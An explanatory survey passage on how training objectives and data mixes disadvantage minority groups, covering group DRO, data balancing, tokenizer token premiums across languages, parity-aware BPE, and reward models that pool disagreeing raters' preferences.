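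This is encouraging, but the systems were bigram models, which predict each word from the one before it and are far simpler than current language models. A single word of context gives little indication of the dialect, so the two groups compete more directly than they would in a large model. The workers were also copying tweets assigned to them, and many probably did not speak the dialect they typed.

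A more general weakness of the rule is that it gives extra weight to any example with a high loss, whether the loss comes from a person whose speech is rare in the data, a garbled sentence or a wrong label. Classical robust statistics, by contrast, discards outliers. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that an attacker could add examples that look like a minority, and they leave open whether one method can both protect unknown groups and resist bad data. A few very hard examples from a group that is well served overall can also dominate training.

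### Overfitting, and the case for plain balancing

Training with group labels does not always help the worst-served group either. Sagawa and colleagues trained large networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. They defined a group as a combination of a label and another feature, such as blond and male, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. The ordinary model was 94.8 percent accurate on average but 41.1 percent accurate on the worst-served group. The model trained with group DRO was also 41.1 percent accurate on that group. Both models had fitted almost every training image, so the training loss was close to zero for every group and group DRO had almost no loss left to reduce.

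Group DRO helped once the researchers stopped the network from memorising its examples. With a much stronger penalty on large parameters, accuracy on the worst-served group rose to 86.7 percent, while average accuracy fell only to 93.5 percent. Under the ordinary objective, the same penalty cut worst-group accuracy from 60.0 to 21.3 percent in a task with bird photographs, because a model that can no longer fit every example loses accuracy on rare cases first. Language models seldom fit their pretraining text perfectly, so memorisation matters more when developers fine-tune a large model on a small labelled collection.

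Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, asked whether group DRO is needed. They compared it with ordinary training on balanced data, which they made by cutting every group to the size of the smallest. Across two image tasks and two text tasks, average worst-group accuracy was 73.5 percent with ordinary training on the full data, 78.8 with balanced data and 80.5 with group DRO. Group DRO's lead over balancing came entirely from MultiNLI, a task in which a model must judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. On the other three tasks, balancing averaged 82.2 percent and group DRO 81.3. Balancing was also about seven times faster per pass through the data.

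This is the best evidence against the strong claim that the objective causes a gap even when the data are balanced. If an average loss on balanced data does about as well as an objective designed for the worst-served group, most of the harm in these tasks came from uneven data. Balancing the data is mathematically a change of objective, since it changes the groups' weights. Even so, counting groups equally is often enough, without searching for the worst-served one.

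This finding has limits. All four collections start out very uneven, and each contains a misleading pattern, such as the link between being male and not being blond, that holds for most examples and fails for a few. Balancing breaks that pattern, but it helps much less when one group is simply harder, as in the capacity example. On MultiNLI, where the misleading pattern is milder, group DRO reached 78.0 percent and balancing reached 68.9. Balancing had kept about 9,000 of 206,000 sentence pairs, but reweighting the full collection did hardly any better, at 69.6.

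Results on legal texts show more clearly that equal numbers of examples from each group may not help. In *FairLex*, Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on cases from four jurisdictions and compared groups by ten attributes, such as language, region and gender. The smallest group was the worst served for only four of the ten. In Swiss cases, public law had the most training examples of any legal area and the lowest score, 56.9 against 83.4 for penal law. Training on equal numbers from each group raised the lowest group score from 44.9 to 48.9 when European Court of Human Rights cases were grouped by accused state, but reduced it from 65.0 to 61.7 when Swiss cases were grouped by language.

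Idrissi and colleagues also found that group labels mattered most during model selection, when developers train many versions of a model with different settings and keep the best. When the researchers chose the version with the highest average accuracy instead of the highest worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. For ordinary training the drop was 15.6 points, more than twice the improvement that any of the methods made over ordinary training. Developers can therefore help the worst-served group without changing the training loss, by checking that group's results before choosing a model.

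### Levelling down

Narrowing the gap between groups is no benefit if everyone is worse off. Suppose the hard group's loss in the capacity example cannot fall below 5, however much capacity it gets, because its labels are noisy. A strong gap penalty would raise the easy group's loss towards 5 without helping anyone. Group DRO would not reward that outcome, but it would not prevent it, because the worst-group loss stays at 5 as long as the easy group's loss does not exceed 5. It would also keep shifting weight to the hard group, which cannot improve.

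Chalkidis and colleagues recorded a clear case of levelling down when they used group DRO to even out performance across legal areas in Swiss cases. The spread between the areas fell from 9.6 to 5.6 points, the smallest of any method they tried, but the average score also fell, from 69.4 to 57.5, and the score for the worst-served area fell from 56.9 to 52.6. Minimising the worst training loss should not hurt the worst group on the training data, so the problem must lie in how the model generalised to new cases. The test cases came from later years, and the mix of outcomes had changed somewhat.

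When the groups were the languages of the Swiss cases, the same method raised the lowest score among German, French and Italian from 65.0 to 69.9, and the average from 67.8 to 70.5. Across all the attributes, however, none of the robust methods was consistently better than ordinary training. The researchers suggest that such methods work in controlled experiments but work less well when groups and labels are both unevenly distributed and change over time.

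### Robust objectives in pretraining

Unequal difficulty is harder to ignore in next-token training, because some text is less predictable than other text even for a perfect model. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) studied a mixture of restaurant reviews and news, measuring perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per word; lower is better). A model trained on 500,000 review sentences had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. When they added news until reviews made up 10 percent of the training text, perplexity on new reviews rose to 43, although the training text still included the same 500,000 review sentences.

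Their remedy first uses an algorithm to sort the sentences into ten topics, so nobody has to label them. A simple model then estimates how predictable each topic is, and the researchers subtract that estimate from the loss, so that a topic counts as badly served only if the main model could do better on it. Finally, training gives more weight to the topics with the largest remaining loss. This lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points, about half of the increase that adding news had caused. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on hotel reviews, which were not in the training text.

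Both corrections were necessary. Without topics, the method gave its weight to broken sentences, and perplexity rose above 80. Without the estimate of difficulty, it gave almost all its weight to news, which is less predictable than reviews, and so favoured the majority. The estimate could itself disadvantage dialects and small languages, because a simple model trained on very little text in them will predict that text badly. The text would then look inherently hard, and training would discount a high loss that more weight could have reduced.

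Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, applied the idea at a larger scale to choose the mix of training data. They ran group DRO on a model with 280 million parameters, treating sources such as Wikipedia, books and web text as the groups. They then used the resulting weights to set each source's share of a new mixture, and trained a model with 8 billion parameters on it. Compared with the default mixture of the Pile, a text collection, the new mixture improved perplexity on every source, including those whose share had shrunk. Average accuracy on test tasks rose by 6.5 points, and the model matched the default version's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer training steps.

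Here, unlike in the capacity example, no group did worse. The default mixture was evidently wasteful, and what a model learns from one source must help it with others. The same might be true of language varieties, but the experiment cannot show this, because a single source such as web text contains many dialects. Average perplexity on web text can improve while perplexity on one dialect gets worse. A modest increase in weight may also not help a very small group, if the threshold that Gu and colleagues found for invented biographies applies to it.

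## How tokenizers built on frequency favour widely written languages

Reweighting changes how much each group's loss counts, but a language model's loss is calculated on tokens, and developers fix the list of tokens before they train the model. The tokenizer has its own objective, which in the most common method is to encode a sample of text in as few tokens as possible. A language that supplies little of the sample therefore has little effect on the list.

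### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) grew out of a method for compressing files. It starts from single characters, or from bytes, the units in which computers store characters. The algorithm counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in the sample, merges the most common pair into a new token wherever it occurs, and counts again. It stops when the vocabulary, the full list of tokens, reaches the size the developer chose.

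Suppose the sample contains 15 English words and 5 Indonesian ones: "book" nine times, "fish" six times, and their translations "buku" three times and "ikan" twice. Every word has four letters, so the sample starts as 80 tokens. The pairs b-o, o-o and o-k each occur nine times, more than any other. If ties go to the leftmost pair, the first three merges produce "bo", "boo" and "book". The next three build "fish" in the same way. The first Indonesian merge, "bu", comes only at step seven, and "ikan" becomes a single token at step twelve.

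If the developer stops after six merges, the words for "book" and "fish" take two tokens in English and eight in Indonesian. The algorithm has done well by its own standard, because no other six merges would save more tokens. A merge saves one token each time its pair occurs, so these six save 45 tokens and leave 35.

Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, write this standard as a formula. The compression rate CR is the length of a text divided by the number of tokens it becomes. For a sample D and a budget of K merges, BPE looks for the list of merges m that gives

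max over m of CR(D; m),

and approximates it by taking the best merge at each step. The length of D is fixed, so this is the same as minimising the total number of tokens. In the example, that total is 15 × 1 + 5 × 4 = 35, where 15 and 5 are the amounts of text in each language and 1 and 4 are the tokens per word. The amounts of text play the same part here as the groups' shares in the average loss.

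Commercial vocabularies have far more than six merges, but they show the same pattern. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, and *The Nordic token tax* (Silfverström, 2026) gives a typical example from it. "Meeting" is a single token, while the Swedish word for it, "mötet", splits into "mö" and "tet".

### What the extra tokens cost

A language's token premium is the number of tokens a text takes in that language divided by the number its English translation takes. In the example above, Indonesian has a premium of 4. *Inherited Weights* (Camara, 2026) measured premiums for 31 languages on articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, using seven tokenizers released in 2023 and 2024. Amharic, one of the main languages of Ethiopia, had a premium of 10 in older tokenizers and 6.8 in the newest commercial one. Indigenous South American languages had premiums between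 1.6 and 2.7. A tokenizer that lacks a script's characters may replace whole stretches of text with an "unknown" token, which makes the count look low, so Camara corrected for this.

AI companies usually charge developers by the token, so with a premium of 6.8, sending a text in Amharic costs 6.8 times as much as sending it in English. The premium also reduces how much text a model can read at once. A model with a limit of 200,000 tokens can read only as much Amharic as would take about 29,000 tokens in English. Replies in Amharic also take longer, because the model writes one token at a time. *The African Language Tax* (2026) describes all three effects as a penalty that speakers face before a model has done anything.

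A research coalition on language fairness in AI extended the comparison to 200 languages. In one model, the language that needed the most tokens used 17 times as many as the one that needed the fewest, according to IT之家's *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响，Token消耗量最高可相差17倍* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Even among the 20 languages most used online, the ratio was between 1.5 and 5. An Indian investor quoted in the report gives tutoring as an example. A good teacher remembers a student's earlier mistakes, but in a language that needs many tokens, a record of those mistakes soon fills the model's context window.

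The coalition also found that the amount of text is only part of the explanation. Asturian has few speakers and does not appear in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, but its token count is fairly low. It uses the Latin alphabet and resembles Italian and other Romance languages, so tokens made for them also fit Asturian text. Camara found a similar effect with a vocabulary built from Portuguese text, which lowered the premium for 11 of 13 languages of the Global South that use the Latin alphabet, compared with every general-purpose tokenizer tested. For Guarani and Quechua, the reduction was about 24 percent. A small language can therefore benefit from a larger one's merges, though this cannot happen in the Indonesian example, where there are no letter pairs in common.

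People in wealthy countries with plenty of online text also pay a premium. Silfverström, a co-founder of the software company Klang, sent the same 3,000 sentences to twelve current models from nine developers. On every model, Swedish cost between 32 and 68 percent more than English, and Finnish cost up to twice as much as English. But the largest premiums fall on the people least able to afford them. Solatorio, Stefanini Vicente and colleagues (2024), at the World Bank, estimated that higher charges for OpenAI's models could affect about 1.5 billion people, most of them speakers of languages from lower-middle-income countries. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023) had already found that speakers of many languages paid more and got poorer results.

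It is less clear whether the extra tokens cause the poorer results. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 African languages and found that models were less accurate in those whose words split into more tokens. The splitting may cause the errors, or a shortage of text may cause both. They also estimate that doubling the number of tokens makes training four times as expensive. The computation does quadruple for attention, the part of a model that relates each token to the others, but most of the rest only doubles.

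### Merging for the worst-compressed language

Foroutan and colleagues changed one step of BPE. Before each merge, their algorithm checks how many tokens each language needs for the same set of translated sentences. It picks the language that needs the most and finds the most common pair in that language's text alone. It then applies the merge to all the text, because a token made for one language may be useful in another. The goal is now

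max over m of the lowest CR(ℓ; m) among all languages ℓ,

which is the tokenizer's version of minimising the worst-group loss.

In the example, English and Indonesian each start with eight tokens for the two words. If the first merge is in English, the merges then alternate between the languages and produce "book" and "buku", so each language ends with five tokens. The sample's total rises from 35 tokens to 44 because three quarters of the sample is English.

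The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. If c₁ to cₙ are the token costs of n languages, from lowest to highest, then

G = (1/n) × [n + 1 − 2 × Σ(n + 1 − i)cᵢ / Σcᵢ].

A value of 0 means that all languages need the same number of tokens for the same content. The token counts of 2 and 8 in the example give 0.3, and counts of 5 and 5 give 0.

The researchers trained tokenizers on samples from two collections of multilingual web text, FineWeb2 and mC4. The balanced samples contained the same number of documents in every language. The unbalanced ones contained more documents in languages with more text online, although the researchers reduced the differences somewhat. They tested the tokenizers on FLORES+, a set of sentences translated into many languages. All results in the table are for vocabularies of 128,000 tokens.

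| Sample for the tokenizer | Languages | Gini, ordinary BPE | Gini, Parity-aware BPE | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb2, unbalanced | 30 | 0.064 | 0.007 | 89% |
| mC4, unbalanced | 30 | 0.067 | 0.027 | 60% |
| mC4, balanced | 30 | 0.051 | 0.027 | 47% |
| mC4, unbalanced | 60 | 0.144 | 0.083 | 42% |

These coefficients are easier to interpret in a simple case where half the languages need the same number of tokens for a given text and the other half need a fixed percentage more. A coefficient of 0.064 then means that the second half needs 29 percent more tokens, and 0.007 means 3 percent more. With 60 languages, the method reduces the equivalent difference from 81 to 40 percent, which is still large.

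Comparing the two 30-language mC4 samples comes close to testing the strong form of the claim. Balancing the sample lowered the coefficient under ordinary BPE only from 0.067 to 0.051. Changing the objective on the same balanced sample lowered it to 0.027, and the new objective did equally well on the unbalanced sample. The choice of objective therefore mattered more for token counts than the mix of data did. The balanced sample had equal numbers of documents in each language but not necessarily equal content, so longer or more varied documents in some languages could explain part of the remaining gap under ordinary BPE. The result covers only how many tokens a text needs, not how well a model handles it.

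Foroutan and colleagues report that the greater equality barely reduces overall compression. On FineWeb2, both methods needed about 36 tokens per sentence on average. But this average gives each of the 30 languages equal weight, so it stays the same when the well-served languages lose as much as the others gain. A company whose users mostly write English would need more tokens in total, as in the example. With 60 languages, even the equal-weight average rose, from about 45 to 47 tokens per sentence, and the share of the vocabulary that appeared in the test text fell from 73 to 59 percent.

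The method needs little translated text. With 100 sentences per language instead of 997, the coefficient on FineWeb2 still fell to 0.014. A more serious limit is the usual practice of splitting text at spaces before merging, which prevents a token from extending beyond a word. The two English words in the example can therefore never take fewer than two tokens. Once a language's common words are all single tokens, further merges do little for it, and the algorithm can keep choosing a language that it cannot improve. One variant limits how often the same language can be chosen within a short run of merges.

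*Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (Arnett et al., 2025) tested ways to reduce token premiums, the extra tokens some languages need to encode the same content. Choosing a suitable vocabulary size for each language reduced these premiums, but simply enlarging the vocabulary did not. Allowing merges across spaces also reduced them and improved compression overall. A multilingual model with one shared tokenizer can't easily use a different vocabulary size for each language, so merging across spaces is probably the more practical change.

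To check whether fairer tokenizers make models perform worse, Foroutan and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters and tested them on up to twelve benchmarks in 22 languages. They used hybrid tokenizers trained on mC4 rather than the tokenizer behind the 89 percent figure. The hybrids make the first half of their merges by the ordinary rule and the second half by the new one. The main hybrid scored higher than ordinary BPE in 14 languages, lower in 6 and the same in 2, but nearly all the differences were smaller than the margin of error.

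The researchers accurately report that they found no evidence of harm, but their test could hardly have detected any. With ordinary BPE, the model scored 31.3 percent in Tamil and 25.0 percent in Bengali, the same as guessing would yield in each language. Because the model had learned so little of what the benchmark measures, its scores cannot show whether a new tokenizer helps or hurts.

### Why equal cost is not equal quality

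Benchmarks are imprecise for small models, so researchers also compare tokenizers by how well the resulting models predict text. They cannot use loss per token, because the tokens differ. Suppose two models with different tokenizers read the same 60-byte sentence. The first model splits it into 15 tokens, with a loss of 4 bits per token, and the second splits it into 30 tokens, with a loss of 2 bits per token. (Loss is measured in bits when the logarithm has base 2.) The second model's loss per token is half as high, but both models have a total loss of 60 bits, so they give the sentence the same probability.

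Bits per byte solves this by dividing the total loss by the length of the original text:

BPB = (1/B) × Σ −log₂ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where B is the number of bytes in the text and p is the probability that the model gave to each token tᵢ after the ones before it. Both models in the example score 60/60 = 1, and lower is better.

Bits per byte is less suitable for comparing languages, because scripts differ in how many bytes they use per character. If a sentence takes 60 bytes, its translation takes 150, and the total loss on each is 60 bits, the sentence scores 1 and the translation scores 0.4. Bits per sentence, measured on translations of the same sentences, avoids this problem.

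Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, used both measures in the largest controlled study so far. They trained 123 models with 54 tokenizers. In the main comparison, every model had 1.27 billion parameters and trained on 9.2 billion tokens from the same mixture of 31 languages, so only the tokenizer differed. The tokenizers varied in their algorithm, in how they split text before merging, in how they encoded characters and in their training text.

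Changing the tokenizer affected every language by more than the chance variation between training runs. The less text the model was trained on in a language, the more that language's bits per byte varied across the 54 tokenizers, with a rank correlation of −0.52 (−1 would mean an exactly reversed order, and 0 no relation). The correlation also held for bits per sentence. Tokenizer rankings differed between languages, and 16 of the 54 tokenizers came first for at least one language.

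Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's sample raised that language's bits per byte in all 31 cases. When the researchers extended the sample from the six largest languages to all 31, prediction improved for 30 of them, and the change for English was too small to distinguish from chance.

Giving small languages an even larger share of the sample made results worse for them. In five tokenizers, Meister and colleagues gave the 30 languages other than English equal shares instead of shares proportional to their available text. This increased the share of the 15 languages with the least text, but their average bits per byte rose in all five tokenizers. The researchers then built a tokenizer in which the languages with the smallest weight in the model's training text had the largest shares. Tamil had the largest share and the largest increase in bits per byte, 0.267.

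The researchers suspect that the models had too little text to learn the new tokens. A model stores a separate list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token and learns those numbers mainly from passages in which the token occurs. Turning "buku" into one token saves space, but the model then has only the occurrences of "buku" to learn from, while the letters b, u and k occur in many other words. Results from training on more text fit this explanation. The first models had gone through their training text two or three times. When the researchers used a larger collection and showed each document once, the increase for Tamil fell to 0.14, and small languages no longer did worse than large ones under the reversed shares.

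Two of the researchers, Clara Meister and Antoine Bosselut, also worked on Parity-aware BPE, and the two studies conflict less than they may seem to. Parity-aware BPE keeps the sample the same and changes the rule for choosing merges. Its 3-billion-parameter models were also trained on 100 billion tokens, about eleven times as many as in the later study, which gave them more opportunity to learn rare tokens. In those models, a few languages had noticeably higher loss per byte than the rest with ordinary BPE, but not with the hybrid tokenizers. Extra vocabulary for a small language probably helps once there is enough text to learn it from and does harm when there is less, but neither study varied the amount of text to find that threshold.

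A tokenizer can therefore make a language cheaper to use while making the model worse at it. More generally, compression is an unreliable guide to quality. In the study of 54 tokenizers, better compression of a language was associated with better prediction, but a tokenizer that compresses well also fits more text into the fixed number of tokens a model receives. When Meister and colleagues adjusted for this in four ways, the relationship remained statistically significant after only one of the adjustments.

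They advise starting from shares in proportion to the available text and evaluating candidate tokenizers separately on each language the model is meant to serve. Nine simple measurements of a tokenizer, such as its compression rate and how often it splits a character, were enough to predict which of two tokenizers would give the better average over the 31 languages. The predictions were right 89 percent of the time when each measurement was made separately for every language, and 74 percent of the time when each was a single overall value. Making these measurements takes far less computation than training a model for every candidate. However, the study covers one vocabulary size and fairly small models, and its main results concern how well the models predict text, not how well they carry out tasks.

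### Whether some languages are harder to model

*The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on why language models perform better in some languages than others. It concludes that the gaps come mostly from choices about tokenizers, encoding and data, and rarely from some languages being inherently harder to predict. If inherent difficulty were the main cause, the gaps might persist under any tokenizer, and the training objective would only reveal differences that already existed between languages.

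In an early comparison of 21 languages, published in 2018, Cotterell and colleagues found that models did worse on those with richer morphology, in which words change form more often to mark tense, number or case. Gerz and colleagues found large differences of the same kind among 50 languages. The usual explanation is that when a verb has dozens of forms, a model gets few examples of each, even if the forms follow regular rules.

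Cotterell and colleagues also found that most of the effect disappeared when they replaced every word with its dictionary form. This shows that word endings caused most of the effect, but not why. Without the endings, a model no longer has to predict them, so the result is compatible with both explanations.

Studies that change only how the same text is split into tokens are more informative. Frequency-based tokenizers often ignore the boundaries between the meaningful parts of words, so the same case ending may appear in different tokens in different words, and a model cannot easily learn that it is the same ending. In 2021, Park and colleagues split words at those boundaries instead, which considerably reduced the disadvantage of languages with rich morphology. Arnett and Bergen later found that morphology predicts performance much less well after accounting for how much content each language's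 training data contains.

That adjustment is necessary because UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, uses one byte for an English letter, two for an Arabic letter and three for a Chinese character. In Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, what a reader sees as one unit may combine several three-byte characters. A Chinese character often expresses more than an English letter, which makes up for some of the difference, but a Devanagari character generally does not. Data with the same number of bytes in each language can therefore contain much less content in some languages than in others. A language may then seem hard for a model to learn when the model was merely trained on less content in it.

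The review's conclusion is well supported for morphology but less so for languages in general. In the studies it covers, these adjustments usually shrink the gaps without removing them. The number of different words in a language's text still strongly predicts how hard the text is to model. Shani and colleagues attribute this mostly to tokenizers and scarce data, but a large stock of rare words would burden any learner. There is less research on syntax, and its results are mixed. The review also mentions that children everywhere learn the language around them, and that languages have no general ranking from easy to hard. This is a reason to doubt that some languages are inherently harder, though children learn from speech and their surroundings, while a language model starts with only text.

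In the 54-tokenizer study, differences between languages accounted for 99.4 percent of the variation in bits per byte, and the choice of tokenizer could affect only the remaining 0.6 percent. The 99.4 percent figure does not measure the languages' inherent difficulty, because they also differed in how much training text they had and how many bytes their scripts use.

Removing the tokenizer also solves only part of the problem. Some newer models read bytes directly, so no language is disadvantaged by the choice of merges. But UTF-8 uses more bytes per character for some scripts than for others. A sentence in a script with three bytes per character therefore makes a longer sequence than its English translation, unless each character expresses correspondingly more. Researchers have designed encodings with shorter codes for such scripts, which reduce the difference but do not eliminate it.

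## How reward models average away disagreement between groups of raters

Preference tuning relies on people's choices between answers, and two groups of raters can supply equally good data while preferring different answers. A reward model trained on both groups can then match the preferences of the raters as a whole without matching those of either group.

### From choices to scores

Most developers build reward models on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Each answer has a score r from the reward model, and a rater picks answer 1 over answer 2 with probability

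P(1 over 2) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)).

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of

−log P(chosen over rejected)

over all the choices in the data, usually without any information about who made them.

Suppose that a share p of the choices between two answers favours answer 1, and that the reward model gives this outcome a probability of q. The average loss is then

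−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

which is lowest when p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), that is, when q = p. The best fit therefore reproduces the pooled preference, the share of all choices that went to answer 1. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that with any number of groups this is the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the choices.

The table applies this to two groups, A and B, who disagree about a pair of answers.

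| Raters from A and B | A picks answer 1 | B picks answer 1 | Pooled preference | Lead of answer 1 in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.41 |

When group A has four times as many raters as the other group, the reward model gives answer 1, which group A prefers, the higher score, and reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards that answer. If the groups are the same size and have exactly opposite preferences, the two answers get the same score, which reflects neither group's clear preference.

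In the last row, the panel is balanced and most of group B still prefers answer 2, but answer 1 wins. This may be fair, depending on why group B's choices are less consistent than group A's. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people choose more consistently when they see a larger difference between the answers. On that assumption, group A sees a difference of 2.2 and group B a difference of only 0.85, so picking answer 1 would also maximise total satisfaction. But group B might be less consistent for other reasons, such as disagreement among its members or raters being in a hurry.

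### How much a strong preference counts

Pooling also limits the influence of a strong preference. Suppose group A makes up 80 percent of the raters and mildly prefers answer 1, picking it with probability 0.7. Answer 1 then gets 56 percent of all votes from group A alone, so it wins even if everyone in group B always picks answer 2 and has a great deal at stake.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that uses customer feedback to tune an assistant for college applicants. Most customers come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The tuned assistant mentions the grant less often, which slightly improves the service for most customers and badly harms the students who need the money.

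"Hidden context" is anything that affects raters' choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as family income. It does little harm if it only adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, because the reward model still generally ranks answers by their average value to the raters. But when groups of raters differ systematically, even unlimited comparisons may not contain enough information to recover that ranking.

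With three or more answers, a single score for each may not match every pooled preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters compare all pairs equally often, the scores rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is essentially its average probability of being preferred to each of the others.

Suppose that 60 percent of raters rank three answers in the order X, Y, Z and 40 percent rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each of the others 60 percent of the time, so its count is 0.6. Y beats X only 40 percent of the time but always beats Z, so its count is 0.7. Y gets the highest score, although most raters like X best. Pooling can therefore favour a compromise over the majority's first choice. The result also depends on which answers the developer chooses to compare, because X would win if Z were left out.

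Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60 percent claimed to prefer Z to Y, Y's count would fall to 0.4 and X would win.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much pooling raters' preferences can reduce average utility. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any model could reach to the average utility the method reaches. A parameter β sets how reliably people pick the answer they value more. At β = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3 percent of the time.

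Now suppose that a fifth of raters value answer a at 1 and answer b at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and b at 0.1. The minority picks a 99.3 percent of the time, and the majority picks it 37.8 percent of the time. Pooled together, the raters pick a with probability 0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378, or almost exactly 0.5. The average utility of a is 0.2 and that of b is 0.08, so a is two and a half times as valuable on average, but the pooled choices show almost no preference between them.

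If there are many answers like b, no method that gets one comparison from each person can find a except by luck. Gölz and colleagues use a construction of this kind to show that no such method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. Standard RLHF can do worse. Without the penalty for straying from the reference model, its worst case lies somewhere between this figure and its square, about 6.4. With the penalty, the worst case grows exponentially with β.

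Pooling can also fail the majority, as it does in that exponential case. Raters there mostly compare answers with a popular one that the reference model almost never writes. Of the other two answers, one is useless to nearly everyone, but a tiny minority loves it, so it beats the popular answer slightly more often than the other one does and gets a higher score. The penalty keeps the tuned model from writing the popular answer, so the model writes the minority's favourite.

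An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the lowest possible distortion, with or without the penalty. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in pairwise choices, instead of scoring answers. But its guarantee covers only average utility across all users, so a small group can still do badly. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes, also ranks models with the Bradley-Terry method, so its top model may not be the most useful on average.

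### What the MaxMin-RLHF theorem proves

Chakraborty and colleagues call their main theorem an impossibility result. It concerns a group's alignment gap, which is the difference in score between a model tuned to that group's own reward and a model tuned to the pooled reward. Both models are scored by the group's own reward, minus the usual penalty.

The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the answer, that these features have a limited size D, and that the data are unlimited. It also assumes that the tuned model gives every answer at least some minimum probability, and that one group's preferences stand further apart than any other's. For that group, with a share s of the choices, the steps of the proof give

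gap ≥ λ ε² (1 − s)² / (64 γ² L D²).

Here ε measures how distinct the group's preferences are, γ is the strength of the penalty, L depends on the minimum probability, and λ measures how independently the features vary. The published formula leaves out the two squares, which makes the guaranteed gap look larger than it is.

The table's example shows the effect of the factor 1 − s. When group B supplies 20 percent of the choices, the pooled preference of 0.74 is 0.64 away from B's preference of 0.1, but only 0.16 away from A's. With equal shares, the pooled preference is 0.4 away from each group's. As B's share rises from 20 to 50 percent, its squared factor falls from 0.64 to 0.25, so balancing the raters reduces the bound but does not remove it.

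This supports only part of the strong claim about balanced data. With equal shares of the data, both groups do worse than they could have, but neither has an advantage. More importantly, the theorem compares the pooled model with one made for a single group. If two groups want different answers to the same question, any model that gives everyone the same answer must disappoint at least one of them, whatever its training objective. To show that averaging in particular is at fault, one has to show that another rule does better with the same raters.

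Chakraborty and colleagues tested this averaging on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, which they tuned to write film reviews. They simulated the raters with a sentiment classifier, which chose the more positive text in 80 percent of the comparisons, and a word count, which chose the shorter text in the other 20 percent. After standard RLHF, the reviews were very positive but longer than the minority wanted. The researchers' own method produced reviews that were both positive and short. The two preferences are compatible, so standard RLHF could have met the minority's preference with little loss to the majority.

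### Rewards for separate groups

Their method, which gave the paper its name, does not need to know in advance who belongs to which group:

1. Start with one reward model for each presumed group, and assign each rater to the model that best predicts their choices.
2. Retrain each reward model on its own raters' choices, and repeat until the assignments settle.
3. During reinforcement learning, find the group with the lowest reward at each step and adjust the language model to raise it.

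A larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 to simulate the raters. It covered three pairs of opposed groups, including one in which the first group wanted answers that a primary school pupil could follow and the second wanted answers that only a specialist could. When these two groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted the first group's choices with 66.8 percent accuracy and the second's with 70.4 percent. Accuracy for the second group fell to 48.8 percent when the first was twice as large, and only a further 6.8 points, to 42.0 percent, when the first was ten times as large.

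The next table shows how often GPT-4 chose the tuned model's answers over those of the original Tulu2-7B, averaged over the three pairs of groups.

| Training | Larger group in the 10:1 mix | Smaller group in the 10:1 mix |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, 10:1 mix | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Two reward models, max-min rule | 56.6% | 57.2% |

Balancing the raters accounts for almost two thirds of the smaller group's improvement. The max-min version also had equal groups, so only the remaining 4.3 points are evidence for changing the objective. Each pair of groups had 50 test prompts, so that difference could be due to chance.

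Groups' rewards are also difficult to compare. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score in one group's reward model would not change its predictions, but it could change which group appears worst off. A max-min rule therefore requires a common scale for the groups' scores, which the raters' comparisons do not provide.

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, avoid this problem by scoring how closely a model's predictions match each group's answers to opinion surveys, on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared three ways of combining the groups' scores during reinforcement learning. The first takes a plain average, the second uses only the lowest score, and the third, their own, gives more weight to groups that have scored badly over previous rounds. If two groups have averaged 0.8 and 0.7, their weights are 0.27 and 0.73.

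The largest improvement came when Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, ranked survey answers by their popularity in different countries. The lowest score for any country was 0.359 under the average rule, 0.420 under the minimum rule and 0.461 under adaptive weighting. The mean across countries also rose, from 0.469 under the average rule to 0.511. The average rule already gave the countries equal weight, so changing the objective narrowed a gap that equal weights had left.

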